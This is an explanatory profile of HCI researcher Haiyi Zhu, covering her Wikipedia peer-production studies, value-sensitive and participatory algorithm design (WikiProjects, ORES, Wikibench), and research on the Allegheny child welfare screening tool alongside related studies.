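# Haiyi Zhu: from online communities research to participatory AI

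## Who is Haiyi Zhu, and what did her doctoral research find?

Haiyi Zhu is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design those systems around people. Much of her recent research concerns AI in areas where a mistake can do serious harm, such as child welfare and mental health care. In this work she uses participatory AI, which means designing or evaluating AI with the people who will use it or be affected by it.

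She began with volunteers. Her doctoral research was about peer production, the work that volunteers do together without formal employment or managers, as on Wikipedia. Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) gives these dates:

- 2009: bachelor's degree in computer science, Tsinghua University, Beijing
- 2012: master's degree in HCI, Carnegie Mellon
- 2015: PhD in HCI, Carnegie Mellon
- 2015 to 2019: assistant professor, University of Minnesota
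- since 2019: faculty member at Carnegie Mellon, with tenure from 2025

Tsinghua offered Zhu no course in HCI, so she came across the field only while applying to doctoral programmes abroad, when she also discovered Carnegie Mellon. In an interview with CMU UXA, a user-experience group at Carnegie Mellon, she said that her earlier studies, which included mathematics and physics, had felt too abstract and that she "wanted to solve some real problems". Even in computer science, she found that she cared about the human side as well as the machine.

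According to her 2019 *Curriculum Vitae*, Zhu's advisers there were Robert Kraut and Aniket Kittur. Kittur had a doctorate in cognitive psychology. Kraut had started out as a social psychologist and then spent twelve years in the telecommunications industry, which, according to his profile at Seoul National University, moved his interest from disciplines to problems. The two had already studied Wikipedia with Bryant Lee, pointing out in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that an extra editor adds labour but also makes everybody harder to coordinate. On a site where nobody can hire, pay or dismiss anyone, it is not obvious who does that coordinating or how.

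Zhu's doctoral work addressed that problem. In October 2015, a month after she arrived in Minnesota, she gave a talk there called "Achieving Success in Peer Production: Contributor Management, Best Practice Transfer and Inter-Community Relationships". The studies of leadership and feedback concern contributor management, and the study of overlapping membership concerns relationships between communities.

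### Shared leadership

Earlier research on leadership in online communities had mostly looked at people with titles, but Zhu and her advisers looked at messages. In *Identifying shared leadership in wikipedia*, Zhu, Kraut and colleagues trained machine-learning models to identify leadership behaviour in 4 million messages between Wikipedia editors. They found it among peripheral editors as well as central ones. In *Effectiveness of shared leadership in online communities* (2012), Zhu, Kraut and Kittur then studied which kinds of leadership were effective, and whether that depended on who was leading. They gave a fuller answer in *Effectiveness of Shared Leadership in Wikipedia* (2013).

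The classification divides leadership into four kinds. Transactional leadership is praise and reward, aversive leadership is criticism and warning, directive leadership is instruction, and person-based leadership is friendliness, such as a welcome or a smiley. The team sorted 500 messages by hand, trained a classifier on them and ran it over the rest. Its agreement with human coders, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.80 for three kinds but only 0.48 for criticism, so criticism was measured least reliably.

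Editors without administrator status sent 64% of the directive messages, which is the main evidence that leadership on Wikipedia is shared. But there were 131,848 of these editors and only 1,723 administrators, so the average administrator sent about forty times as many directive messages as the average editor without that status.

To estimate the messages' effects, Zhu and colleagues tracked 31,676 editors week by week, for a total of about 2 million editor-weeks. Because busy editors attract messages, they could not simply compare editors who received messages with those who did not. They used propensity score matching, which meant estimating from past activity how likely each editor was to receive a message in a given week, then pairing each recipient with a non-recipient who had almost the same likelihood. The outcome was the change in the logarithm of weekly edits from the week before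 to the week after.

Editors who received a message outside the four leadership kinds edited about 33% more than those who received no message. Friendliness added a further 23%, praise 19% and instruction 8.6%, while criticism subtracted 14%. (These percentages are the paper's own approximations from a log scale.) Editors who received a critical message therefore still edited more than those who received none. Messages from administrators had stronger effects, both positive and negative. Their criticism, for instance, subtracted a further 9.5%.

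Recipients' editing hardly changed on average, while their matched partners' editing fell by about 45%, so these percentages reflect a smaller decline rather than growth. The messages may not have caused the difference, because an editor in the middle of a lively collaboration will both receive messages and keep editing, whatever the messages contain. Matching can only balance what the researchers measured, and Zhu and colleagues point to unmeasured traits, such as politeness, that could affect both the messages a person receives and what that person does next.

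### The feedback experiment

To address this, the team sent the messages themselves, at random, between August and November 2011 to people who had just created a Wikipedia article. The experiment is the second study in the 2013 leadership paper. It appears to be the same one that Zhu, Amy Zhang, Jiping He, Kraut and Kittur presented that year at CHI, a leading HCI conference, as "Effects of Peer Feedback on Contribution".

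A script picked new articles at random, and the researchers kept only those with something to praise and something to correct, so that any kind of feedback would be accurate. One author in five received no message. The rest received a base message, which noted only that the sender had seen the new article. The script decided at random, with even odds, whether to include each of four additions: praise, criticism, a request, and a friendly greeting with a friendly sign-off. This gave sixteen possible messages, and the researchers could assess each addition by comparing all the messages that had it with all those that didn't.

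The predictions came from Feedback Intervention Theory, a psychological theory that people compare their performance with a standard and try to close any gap. Criticism exposes a gap in a particular piece of work, so it should increase effort on that piece. A request sets a new standard and should have the same effect. Praise signals that the work is already good enough, so it gives no reason to improve it, but it raises confidence and so may increase effort on other work. Friendliness is directed at the person, so it should also increase effort more generally.

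Over the following month the team counted edits to the article in question and, separately, edits anywhere else on Wikipedia. Their statistical model allowed for editors who never logged in and so never saw the message. For newcomers, meaning people with under six months on the site and fewer than four earlier messages, the results were these:

| Addition to the message | Example | Edits to the article in question | Edits elsewhere on Wikipedia |
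|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | The content is well organised | No significant effect | About 3.7 times as many |
| Criticism | The article has no references | About 4 times as many | No significant effect |
| Request | Please improve a related article | About 9 times as many | No significant effect |
| Friendliness | A greeting and "Happy editing!" | No significant effect | About 9 times as many |

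The pattern fits the theory closely, but the multipliers should be read with caution. The paper reports 703 editors in the experiment, while its descriptive table covers 605, of whom only 132 were newcomers. Just 47 newcomers received a request. The standard error on the ninefold effect of a request implies a 95% range from a little over twofold to more than thirtyfold. Edits to the related article also counted for people who received a request, but not for others, which can only have increased the request's measured effect.

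The multipliers compare one message with another, not with no message. Newcomers who received only the base message did roughly a sixth as much work on their article as those who received no message. Adding up the coefficients in the published model gives about 1.3 times the no-message level for a base message plus a request, about 0.7 times for a base message plus criticism, and between five and six times for a base message with both. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was small, but they make "criticise newcomers and they will work harder" a poor summary of the result.

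None of the additions, however, had a significant effect on how much experienced editors edited. Some seem to have done the opposite of what the message suggested, since those who received a request added 63% fewer words to the articles concerned than those who did not. One wrote back that the sender was "still wet behind the ears". Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause was psychological reactance, the urge to resist persuasion, and that it was stronger because the senders were often less experienced than the editors they were advising. They recommend that senior members receive such messages from other senior members.

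Because the messages were randomly assigned, these differences are, within the limits of chance, effects of the messages, but the feedback Wikipedia editors usually receive may have different effects. The team deliberately kept its criticism polite, whereas real editors sometimes threatened to block people. This may explain why criticism lowered general activity in the observational study but not in the experiment. The politeness was partly an ethical choice. According to the university lecture *Collaborative struggles and successes*, the messages did not mention an experiment and nobody signed a consent form, though the researchers did not hide their affiliation. Carnegie Mellon's review board and Wikipedia's research committee had both approved the study.

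Later work suggests that kindness may have smaller effects than the table indicates. Researchers writing for Nieman Lab described an experiment in which they organised volunteers to thank Wikipedia editors. The thanks raised two-week retention by 2 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the time people gave over six weeks. A thank-you is less substantial than a personal message about one's new article, so both results can be right. Still, a decade after Zhu's experiment, *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) described it as unclear which measures attract and keep newcomers at scale, even though studies had found benefits from friendly help, awards and structured introductions.

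### Overlapping membership

The third study examined whole communities rather than individual editors. Most people who join one online community also join others, and it was unclear whether this helps or hurts the communities. Shared members bring skills and contacts from elsewhere, but they have less time for each community. In *The Impact of Membership Overlap on the Survival of Online Communities*, Zhu, Kraut and Kittur (2013) tested the effect of shared membership on 5,673 wikis hosted by Wikia, a free service whose communities wrote about subjects such as Star Wars and healthy recipes. They presented the work at an information systems conference in Milan, and under the same title at CHI in 2014.

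They measured the overlap of community $i$ as

$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}}{n_i}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the number of members it shares with community $j$ in a given month and $n_i$ is its own number of members. This equals the average number of other communities in which its members are active, and the mean across the data was 1.13. A wiki counted as dead in a month if nobody did anything there for the next three. By that test 13% died each month, though a dead wiki could come back to life.

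The results are hazard ratios, which give the factor by which the monthly risk of death changes when overlap rises by one unit on a log scale. For overlap in general the ratio was 0.92, an 8% lower risk, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.98. That is a modest effect, and it hides larger ones that point in opposite directions. When a new wiki shared members with mature wikis, the ratio was 0.79. When a mature wiki shared members with new ones, it was 1.45. (New meant under ten months old.)

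Which members were shared also mattered. Sharing people who were central to some other community gave a ratio of 0.76. When those people were central to both communities, the estimate was 804, with an interval from 14.7 to 44,000. That estimate is too imprecise to take literally because such people were very rare in the data. At most, it supports the conclusion that a community is at risk when its own core members are also central to another.

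Nobody assigned members to wikis, and the study did not use matching either. The analysis controlled for the number of members, the amount of activity and the presence of Wikia staff, but a subject with a keen following may both attract experienced editors to a wiki and help it survive. The study found that young wikis with experienced members from elsewhere tended to last, but it does not show that recruiting such people will save a failing wiki.

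There was also contrary evidence from Usenet, an older network of online discussion groups. In *The Impact of Membership Overlap on Growth*, Wang, Butler and Ren had followed 240 Usenet groups for 64 months and found that groups sharing members grew more slowly. Zhu and colleagues suggested that sharing members might help up to a point and then hurt, since the Usenet groups were old and crowded, with an average overlap of 7.56. This is plausible, but their own test for such a curve was not statistically significant, and growth is a different outcome from survival. *Niche Dynamics in Complex Online Community Ecosystems* (2025) places both studies in an early line of work that related overlap to growth and survival. It also describes a 2022 method from TeBlunthuis and Hill that tries to address the question more directly, by inferring from activity over time whether communities compete with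 or help each other.

### Honours

*Effectiveness of Shared Leadership in Wikipedia* won the Human Factors Prize for 2013. Facebook made Zhu a graduate fellow in 2014, covering her tuition and fees for the final year of her doctorate and paying a further $37,000. In 2016, when she was already at Minnesota and about to turn to designing algorithms, she shared the Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence with Kraut, Kittur, Moira Burke and Yuqing Ren.

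## How did she turn from online communities to the design of algorithms?

Zhu spent most of her four years at the University of Minnesota studying volunteers who work together online, as she had before. Her 2019 *Curriculum Vitae* also lists papers on Airbnb, Couchsurfing and citizen science, but it was her work on WikiProjects that led her to algorithms. WikiProjects are groups of Wikipedia editors who organise themselves to improve the coverage of a subject such as medicine or military history. In 2017 she published two papers with Yuqing Ren, Loren Terveen and her doctoral student Bowen Yu on what makes members of online production groups productive and why they leave. Her next project was a tool to find new members for WikiProjects.

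Terveen, a computer scientist at Minnesota who supervised Yu jointly with Zhu, brought experience of matching volunteers with work from helping to create SuggestBot, which recommends articles to Wikipedia editors. Aaron Halfaker, then at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had created ORES, a machine-learning service that scores edits and articles for quality and likely damage. His earlier research had linked Wikipedia's loss of newcomers to the automated tools that reverted their first edits.

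### Value-sensitive algorithm design

Developers usually build a decision-making algorithm by choosing one outcome to predict, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, and training a model on records of past cases. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, argued that this approach can fail in two ways. First, developers may not involve the people who will use the algorithm or live with its results, and those people may then resist it even when it predicts more accurately than humans do. Second, the records consist largely of human judgements, so a model trained on them can repeat old prejudices, and they don't show how people would like the future to differ from the past.

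In *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a conference abstract from June 2018, Zhu and Terveen had put a different fault first, that a single prediction target cannot capture everything that matters in a real decision. The full paper kept that point but began with the missing stakeholders.

The method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone who uses or runs the system or feels its effects, and find out what they value and where their values conflict.
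2. Choose algorithmic approaches that fit those values, and build prototypes.
3. Work out acceptable ways to recruit participants, deploy the prototypes and collect feedback.
4. Deploy the prototypes and revise them in response to the feedback.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the algorithm, how accurately it solves their problem, and what it does to the community.

WikiProjects badly needed recruits. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. The team posted questions on the talk pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to prefer editors with some experience, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep its beginners. Some organisers trusted shared interests more than personal ties to show who would fit in, although research on 15 years of WikiProject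 data had found that newcomers with either did well. Organisers also did not want a machine to send the invitations.

To turn these preferences into a design, the team followed a rule that GroupLens' *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, a post on the Minnesota research lab's blog, describes. It removed any option that some stakeholders strongly opposed, and favoured options that some liked and nobody strongly opposed. Automatic invitations therefore went, and the tool only suggested names to organisers. Beginners stayed in. The team ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999, because the experienced ones might have crowded the others out of a joint list. It also built four methods for judging fit, which organisers then rated:

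| Method | What it measures | Average rating out of 5 | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Co-edit-based | Overlap with the articles that current members edit | 2.76 | 28% |
| Category-based | Similarity between the editor's topics and the project's | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Edits to current members' talk pages | 2.33 | 22% |

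Over six months, 16 organisers from 18 projects actively used the tool. The team sent out 385 suggestions, and organisers rated 229 of them and issued 100 invitations. That is about one invitation for every four suggestions, so the higher rates in the table probably cover only the rated ones. The simplest method, counting recent edits, did significantly better than the others. Organisers invited beginners almost as often as experienced editors (32% against 34%), so experienced editors did not crowd beginners out, which had been a concern.

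The effect on the people invited is less clear. Experienced editors whom an organiser invited became significantly more active in the project than a baseline group. But Zhu and colleagues do not report a similar gain for beginners among their main findings, even though beginners were included in order to retain them. Organisers also chose whom to invite, so part of the gain may come from their picking editors who were already likely to become more active.

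The team learned some of its lessons from mistakes. The first batch of suggestions included editors whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a filter. Organisers found the explanations, which drew on academic research, unhelpful, so the team rewrote them to say why each candidate might be useful to the project. It also withdrew two methods whose logic confused people and brought back only one. All this took nine months, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may require more resources than the usual one. The organisers' comments were warm, but these were people who had signed up for the tool. In their abstract, Zhu and Terveen had left open how to translate values into computation systematically and how to explain an algorithm to people without technical training.

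### Explaining an algorithm, and judging it fair

In an experiment with 199 people, Zhu's group tested how well different interfaces helped people understand an algorithm that made university admissions decisions (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019). The interfaces were either interactive or static, and only some showed the algorithm's inner workings. Both interactivity and showing the inner workings improved understanding. Interactivity helped more but took people more time. Neither the interface nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions. A good explanation may therefore help people criticise an algorithm, but developers should not count on it to make them trust it.

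In St Paul, the other half of Minnesota's Twin Cities, the authorities dropped a plan to predict juvenile delinquency after residents objected that it might be biased against children of colour. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) cites that case as a reason to study what makes people consider an algorithm fair.

They recruited 590 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed 579 responses. Each worker read that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The researchers randomly varied four things in the description: who had built the algorithm, how much the organisation published about it, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions.

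They also varied a table of error rates. In one version the rates were almost equal across groups, while in the other the algorithm made errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, with further gaps by age and race. Each worker then received a pass or fail that was really random and answered six questions about fairness on a seven-point scale. Afterwards the researchers revealed the deception.

Failing lowered the fairness score by 1.03 points, while the biased error rates lowered it by only 0.40. None of the facts about development had a significant effect on its own, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation, but they did change how people reacted to bias. With the other features at their baseline settings, the published model implies that bias lowered the score by about one point if an outside company had built the algorithm, but by almost nothing if an in-house team had.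 Openness also increased the effect of bias. Their own result barely changed the ratings of people with more than a bachelor's degree, though there were only 70 of them.

These results make it harder to judge an algorithm by asking the people it affects. A tool that approves most applicants could earn high ratings even if it wrongly rejects members of one minority, and a well-balanced tool could earn low ratings because it has to turn many people down. Wang and colleagues advise those who collect such feedback to measure this bias or account for it in their models. It also follows from the finding that they should ask people what they want before they know their own result, and hear from those who stand to lose as well as those who stand to gain. The WikiProject team surveyed organisers before building anything, but most of its later ratings and comments came from the organisers whom the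 tool was meant to serve.

The experiment is weaker evidence against participation itself. Workers rated a finished system once, on their own, without discussing its aims or the alternatives. None of the descriptions had workers helping to design the algorithm, so the lack of an effect from procedure is little evidence of what real involvement would do. Wang and colleagues also concede that participants may not have believed the descriptions. Participation should also bring self-interest to light, because a designer needs to know who loses from a system and how, but an average of self-interested reactions is not a measure of fairness.

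### What Wikipedia's editors wanted from ORES

Zhu continued this work at Carnegie Mellon with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Funding for the project, "Incorporating and Balancing Stakeholder Values in Algorithm Design", began in August 2019, a month before she moved. She led it with Terveen, Halfaker, Mark Snyder and the computer scientist Steven Wu. The award was originally $500,000 over three years, but her 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* lists it as $516,000, with an end date of July 2023.

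Halfaker's ORES was an obvious system to study because it served 42 language editions of Wikipedia and supplied scores to many other tools. For *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 people about it, including Foundation staff, volunteer developers, outside researchers and editors. The interviewees shared five values: ORES and the tools built on it should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to humans, suit different ways of working, encourage newcomers and other underrepresented editors, and help establish which people and algorithms the community could trust.

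The team had expected different groups to want different things, but it found conflicts between the values and no obvious conflict between the groups. For instance, automated tools can remove a bad edit within seconds, which saves work but discourages well-meaning beginners. One developer suggested leaving some harmless errors in place for a while.

Halfaker described a similar trade-off in the model. He had left out editors' records of past warnings, which he called "rap sheets", because he wanted ORES to evaluate the edit, not the person. He estimated that this choice almost doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check.

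Halfaker wanted anyone to be able to experiment with ORES, but this openness also caused problems. A developer on Spanish Wikipedia used ORES to build Patrobot, which automatically reverted edits scored as more likely damaging than not. At that threshold, three out of four of its judgements were wrong. Patrobot ran for weeks, and the community had no way to turn it off.

Halfaker was both an interviewee and a co-author, which gave the study unusual access but also a risk of bias. Smith and colleagues kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results, and asked the wider Wikipedia community to comment on a draft. The community endorsed the five values. Newcomers were hard to recruit, so the agreement the study reports is mostly among people who had stayed. Editors who left after an algorithm rejected their work might have ranked the values differently.

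### Wikibench

Interviews can establish what a community values, but testing whether a particular model is consistent with those values requires someone to assemble examples and decide the right answers. The labels behind ORES came from Wikilabels, a separate website where one volunteer judged each edit alone. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, a system that lets editors assemble and label examples together on Wikipedia itself. Tzu-Sheng Kuo led the project as a doctoral student of Zhu and Kenneth Holstein. Halfaker, by then at Microsoft, was again a co-author.

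Wikibench adds a panel to the page where editors already compare the old and new versions of an article. In the panel, they record whether an edit is damaging, whether its author acted in good faith and how confident they are. Each editor's answers form an individual label that nobody else can change.

Each edit also has a primary label, which is meant to express the community's consensus. It starts as a copy of the first individual label, and anyone can then change it or open a discussion. The team avoided majority voting because Wikipedia's own norms favour discussion over polls. Keeping both kinds of label preserves disagreement that a single answer would hide. If labellers disagree with high confidence, they probably hold different views, while disagreement with low confidence suggests that the edit is ambiguous.

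Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. They soon found the team's definition of "damaging" too vague and rewrote it to exclude edits that make an article neither better nor worse. They also removed edits that only administrators could see, so that the whole community could inspect the data. In a separate test, five other editors, who saw neither label, discussed 33 edits that were labelled differently in Wikibench and Wikilabels. Their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels.

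By then the Wikimedia Foundation had developed a model called Revert-Risk to replace ORES in detecting damaging edits. ORES had learned from volunteers' explicit judgements, while Revert-Risk learned from which edits other people had reverted. Its developers reported that it predicted reverts better than ORES in almost all scenarios. But on the Wikibench data, given one damaging and one harmless edit at random, ORES ranked the damaging one as riskier 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Editors revert edits for many reasons besides damage. In one case Revert-Risk flagged an anti-vandalism edit because the vandal kept undoing such edits.

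The comparison favours the model trained on the same kind of judgement that the test uses, but this also illustrates Kuo and colleagues' point that a record of what people did is not a record of what they think should happen. The five-point gap is only preliminary evidence because the labels came from just twelve editors. Damaging edits also made up 61% of the data, far more than on Wikipedia as a whole. The participants wrote a notice for the dataset warning that it was not a representative sample and asking for "a strong consensus" before anyone used it on Wikipedia outside the project.

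## What did her work at Carnegie Mellon find about AI in public services?

At Carnegie Mellon, Zhu began to study algorithms that public agencies use on people who have little choice in the matter. Families reported for child neglect, for example, can't leave if they dislike a tool, as Wikipedia editors can. Her regular partners in this work were two colleagues at the university, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Kenneth Holstein. Wu, a computer scientist who had joined her project on stakeholder values, led a $1,037,000 grant from the National Science Foundation and Amazon on fairness in human-algorithm collaboration, with Zhu as co-investigator. Holstein, an HCI researcher, led a $350,193 grant with her from the consulting firm PwC on the earliest stages of AI projects. All three worked on her team's best-known study, which examined a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

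### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the family (send the case for investigation). Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help them decide.

The AFST predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), it combines records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county systems, but race is not an input. Each child in the household gets a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest. A caseworker recommends what to do and a supervisor decides. If the score is above 17 and there is a child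 of 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. The investigators who then visit the family do not see the score.

The first version, which Zhu's team studied, also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Staff saw the higher of the two predictions. That version also used public assistance records, which the county removed in 2018.

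The tool still appears to be in use, since Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page online in October 2026, describes it in the present tense. The page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of harm to a child, but the model predicts removal from home, which is an official decision. Children can suffer harm without being removed, and any bias in past removals can carry over into the scores.

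### Workers with the tool, and the tool alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions workers made using the AFST with those the tool would have produced alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, but the team studied that possibility because critics feared an agency might one day automate the decision to save money. The main measure was the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children. In the first analysis, this gap was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it.

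On 19 April 2022, ten days before the conference at which the team was to present the paper, county employees told the researchers that the county used a different dataset for its own analyses. They also said that the variable identifying individual children contained errors. The county sent new data on 27 April, and two days later the team issued a rerun of every quantitative result: Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. Its screen-in rates were these:

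| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points | Gap in the first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |

The gap was 7.1 points for workers using the tool and 17.9 points for the tool alone, a difference of 10.8 points. But the workers' gap was only 0.7 points smaller than it had been before the county had the tool. The paper's title accurately describes the comparison with the tool alone, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the change from before the county had the tool.

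The size of the first difference depends partly on the cutoff. "The tool alone" means investigating every child in the high-risk band, which ran from 15 to 20. In the first analysis, that rule would have investigated about the same share of Black and white children as the workers did, 62% against 58%. In the corrected data, it would have investigated 59%, while the workers investigated 47%. Some of the 10.8 points may therefore come from comparing a stricter policy with a more lenient one.

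A higher cutoff would not have removed the gap, however. If the county had investigated only the children whose scores triggered the mandatory protocol, it would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The gap would have been 11.7 points, although the county would have investigated far fewer families than it did under the workers' decisions.

Cheng and colleagues had found the tool alone more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. When the analysis was rerun with the new data, the tool alone was 48.4% accurate and workers using it were 50.4% accurate. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion, writing that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They had already warned that accuracy is hard to measure here because the decision affects the outcome, since an investigation can itself lead to a removal. An apparent rise of about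 10 points in the overall screen-in rate after the tool was introduced also disappeared in the rerun.

The team observed and interviewed workers to find out why they departed from the scores. Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers considered each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. The workers were also trying to achieve something different from what the tool predicts, so judging them on its predictions alone could be misleading.

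GroupLens' blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes one such case. A relative had reported a couple for cocaine use, a filthy house and leaving their one-year-old alone, and official records showed past drug problems. But a visit had shown that the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and the father had a job, though he said he was using again. A score based on old records can easily miss changes like these.

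A later study, Wildeman (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, supports the Zhu team's account of workers' reasoning. It used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. But they did not object to such tools on principle. The study does not show that workers' disagreements with scores generally narrow racial gaps.

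### The dispute over the finding

The Associated Press, in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), reported the team's findings on the day of the rerun. Erin Dalton, director of the county's Department of Human Services, objected to the comparison but did not challenge the figures. She called the tool-alone case a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the AFST, and said the county would never let the tool decide alone. Logan Stapleton, one of the study's two lead authors, replied that agencies differ in how far they mean to automate such decisions.

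The figure for the tool alone shows what the scores would do without human judgement, which matters to any agency considering relying on them more. But Dalton was right that it does not describe what happened to families in Allegheny County. For them, the more relevant question is whether the tool made the county's decisions more or less unequal than before.

Rittenhouse and colleagues addressed that question using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the AFST, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Their 2023 draft had put the reduction at 19%. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points, or 48%. The gap in removals from home within three months also fell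 by about half, though that estimate was less certain.

Zhu's team mainly compares workers who used the tool against the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who used the tool against workers who had no tool. It is quite possible that workers with the tool do better than both the tool alone and workers without it.

They also differ on what counts as a fair result. A rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more treats children with the same score identically, so it has no racial gap by Rittenhouse's same-score measure. But more Black children have high scores, so the same rule produces the overall gap of 17.9 points. Which measure matters more depends on whether the scores reflect real differences in danger or differences in how closely public agencies have watched families. Cheng and colleagues accept that a gap could be justified if one group of children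 were at greater risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that a gap remained after the tool was introduced, even among children who seemed to face the same danger.

Most of the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, which the county usually investigates by default. The racial gap among these reports fell by 6.0 points. Before the tool, staff had been less likely to investigate a high-scoring report if it involved white children, so using the same default for all children brought the two rates closer together. This suggests that workers' freedom to disagree with the tool does not always reduce disparity, since limiting that freedom for the highest scores seems to have helped.

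The 31% figure warrants caution. Two of the study's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the AFST under contract and still work with the county on other projects. In 2022 the Associated Press described an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no statistically significant effect on this disparity. In the published study, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded over time, though the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, another change that affected Black and white families differently could account for part of the result.

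The corrected data from Zhu's team show a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1. That analysis covers fewer years, counts children instead of reports and does not adjust for the type of allegation, so the two estimates may differ. Together they give little support to the fear that the AFST, as the county used it, made screening more unequal, though how much it helped is less certain.

### A randomised test in Colorado

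Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a stronger test in a large Colorado county with a similar tool, also developed by Vaithianathan and colleagues. The experiment lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and for a random half of households they could see the tool's score from 1 to 20. They were free to ignore the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default.

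The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which do not depend on the judgement of child welfare staff. In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced injury admissions by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, though this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them.

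With the score available, workers chose differently which families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits of these kinds. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The workers' notes mentioned custody, siblings and the timing of events more often.

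The county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They concluded that workers using the score would probably do better than the algorithm alone, for both child safety and equity. Zhu's team also thought that workers add something the model lacks, but Grimon and Mills had better evidence about children's welfare.

The experiment provides less evidence about race, since only 170 of the children, under 4%, were Black. Low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children when workers had no score, and about equally likely when they had one. That is a large change, but some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The tool also appeared to halve disparities in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of those reductions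 was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and corrected.

### What workers and families asked for

Much of Zhu's work with Holstein is about who gets a say in a tool before an agency starts using it. In Allegheny County, Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners who used the AFST, told the Associated Press that his team "didn't have much input" into its development. Zhu, Holstein and their students published two more studies with child welfare workers in 2022. One examined what workers wanted from algorithmic support, and the other used sketches of possible interfaces to explore where AI-assisted decisions go wrong.

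Parents had even less influence, and most could not find out their scores. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, told the Associated Press that some of her clients asked whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance. She could not tell them, because the county does not disclose scores to families or their lawyers. Frank wanted families to see everything in their files. Dalton feared that showing parents their scores might discourage them from seeking help. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, thought withholding the scores was unethical.

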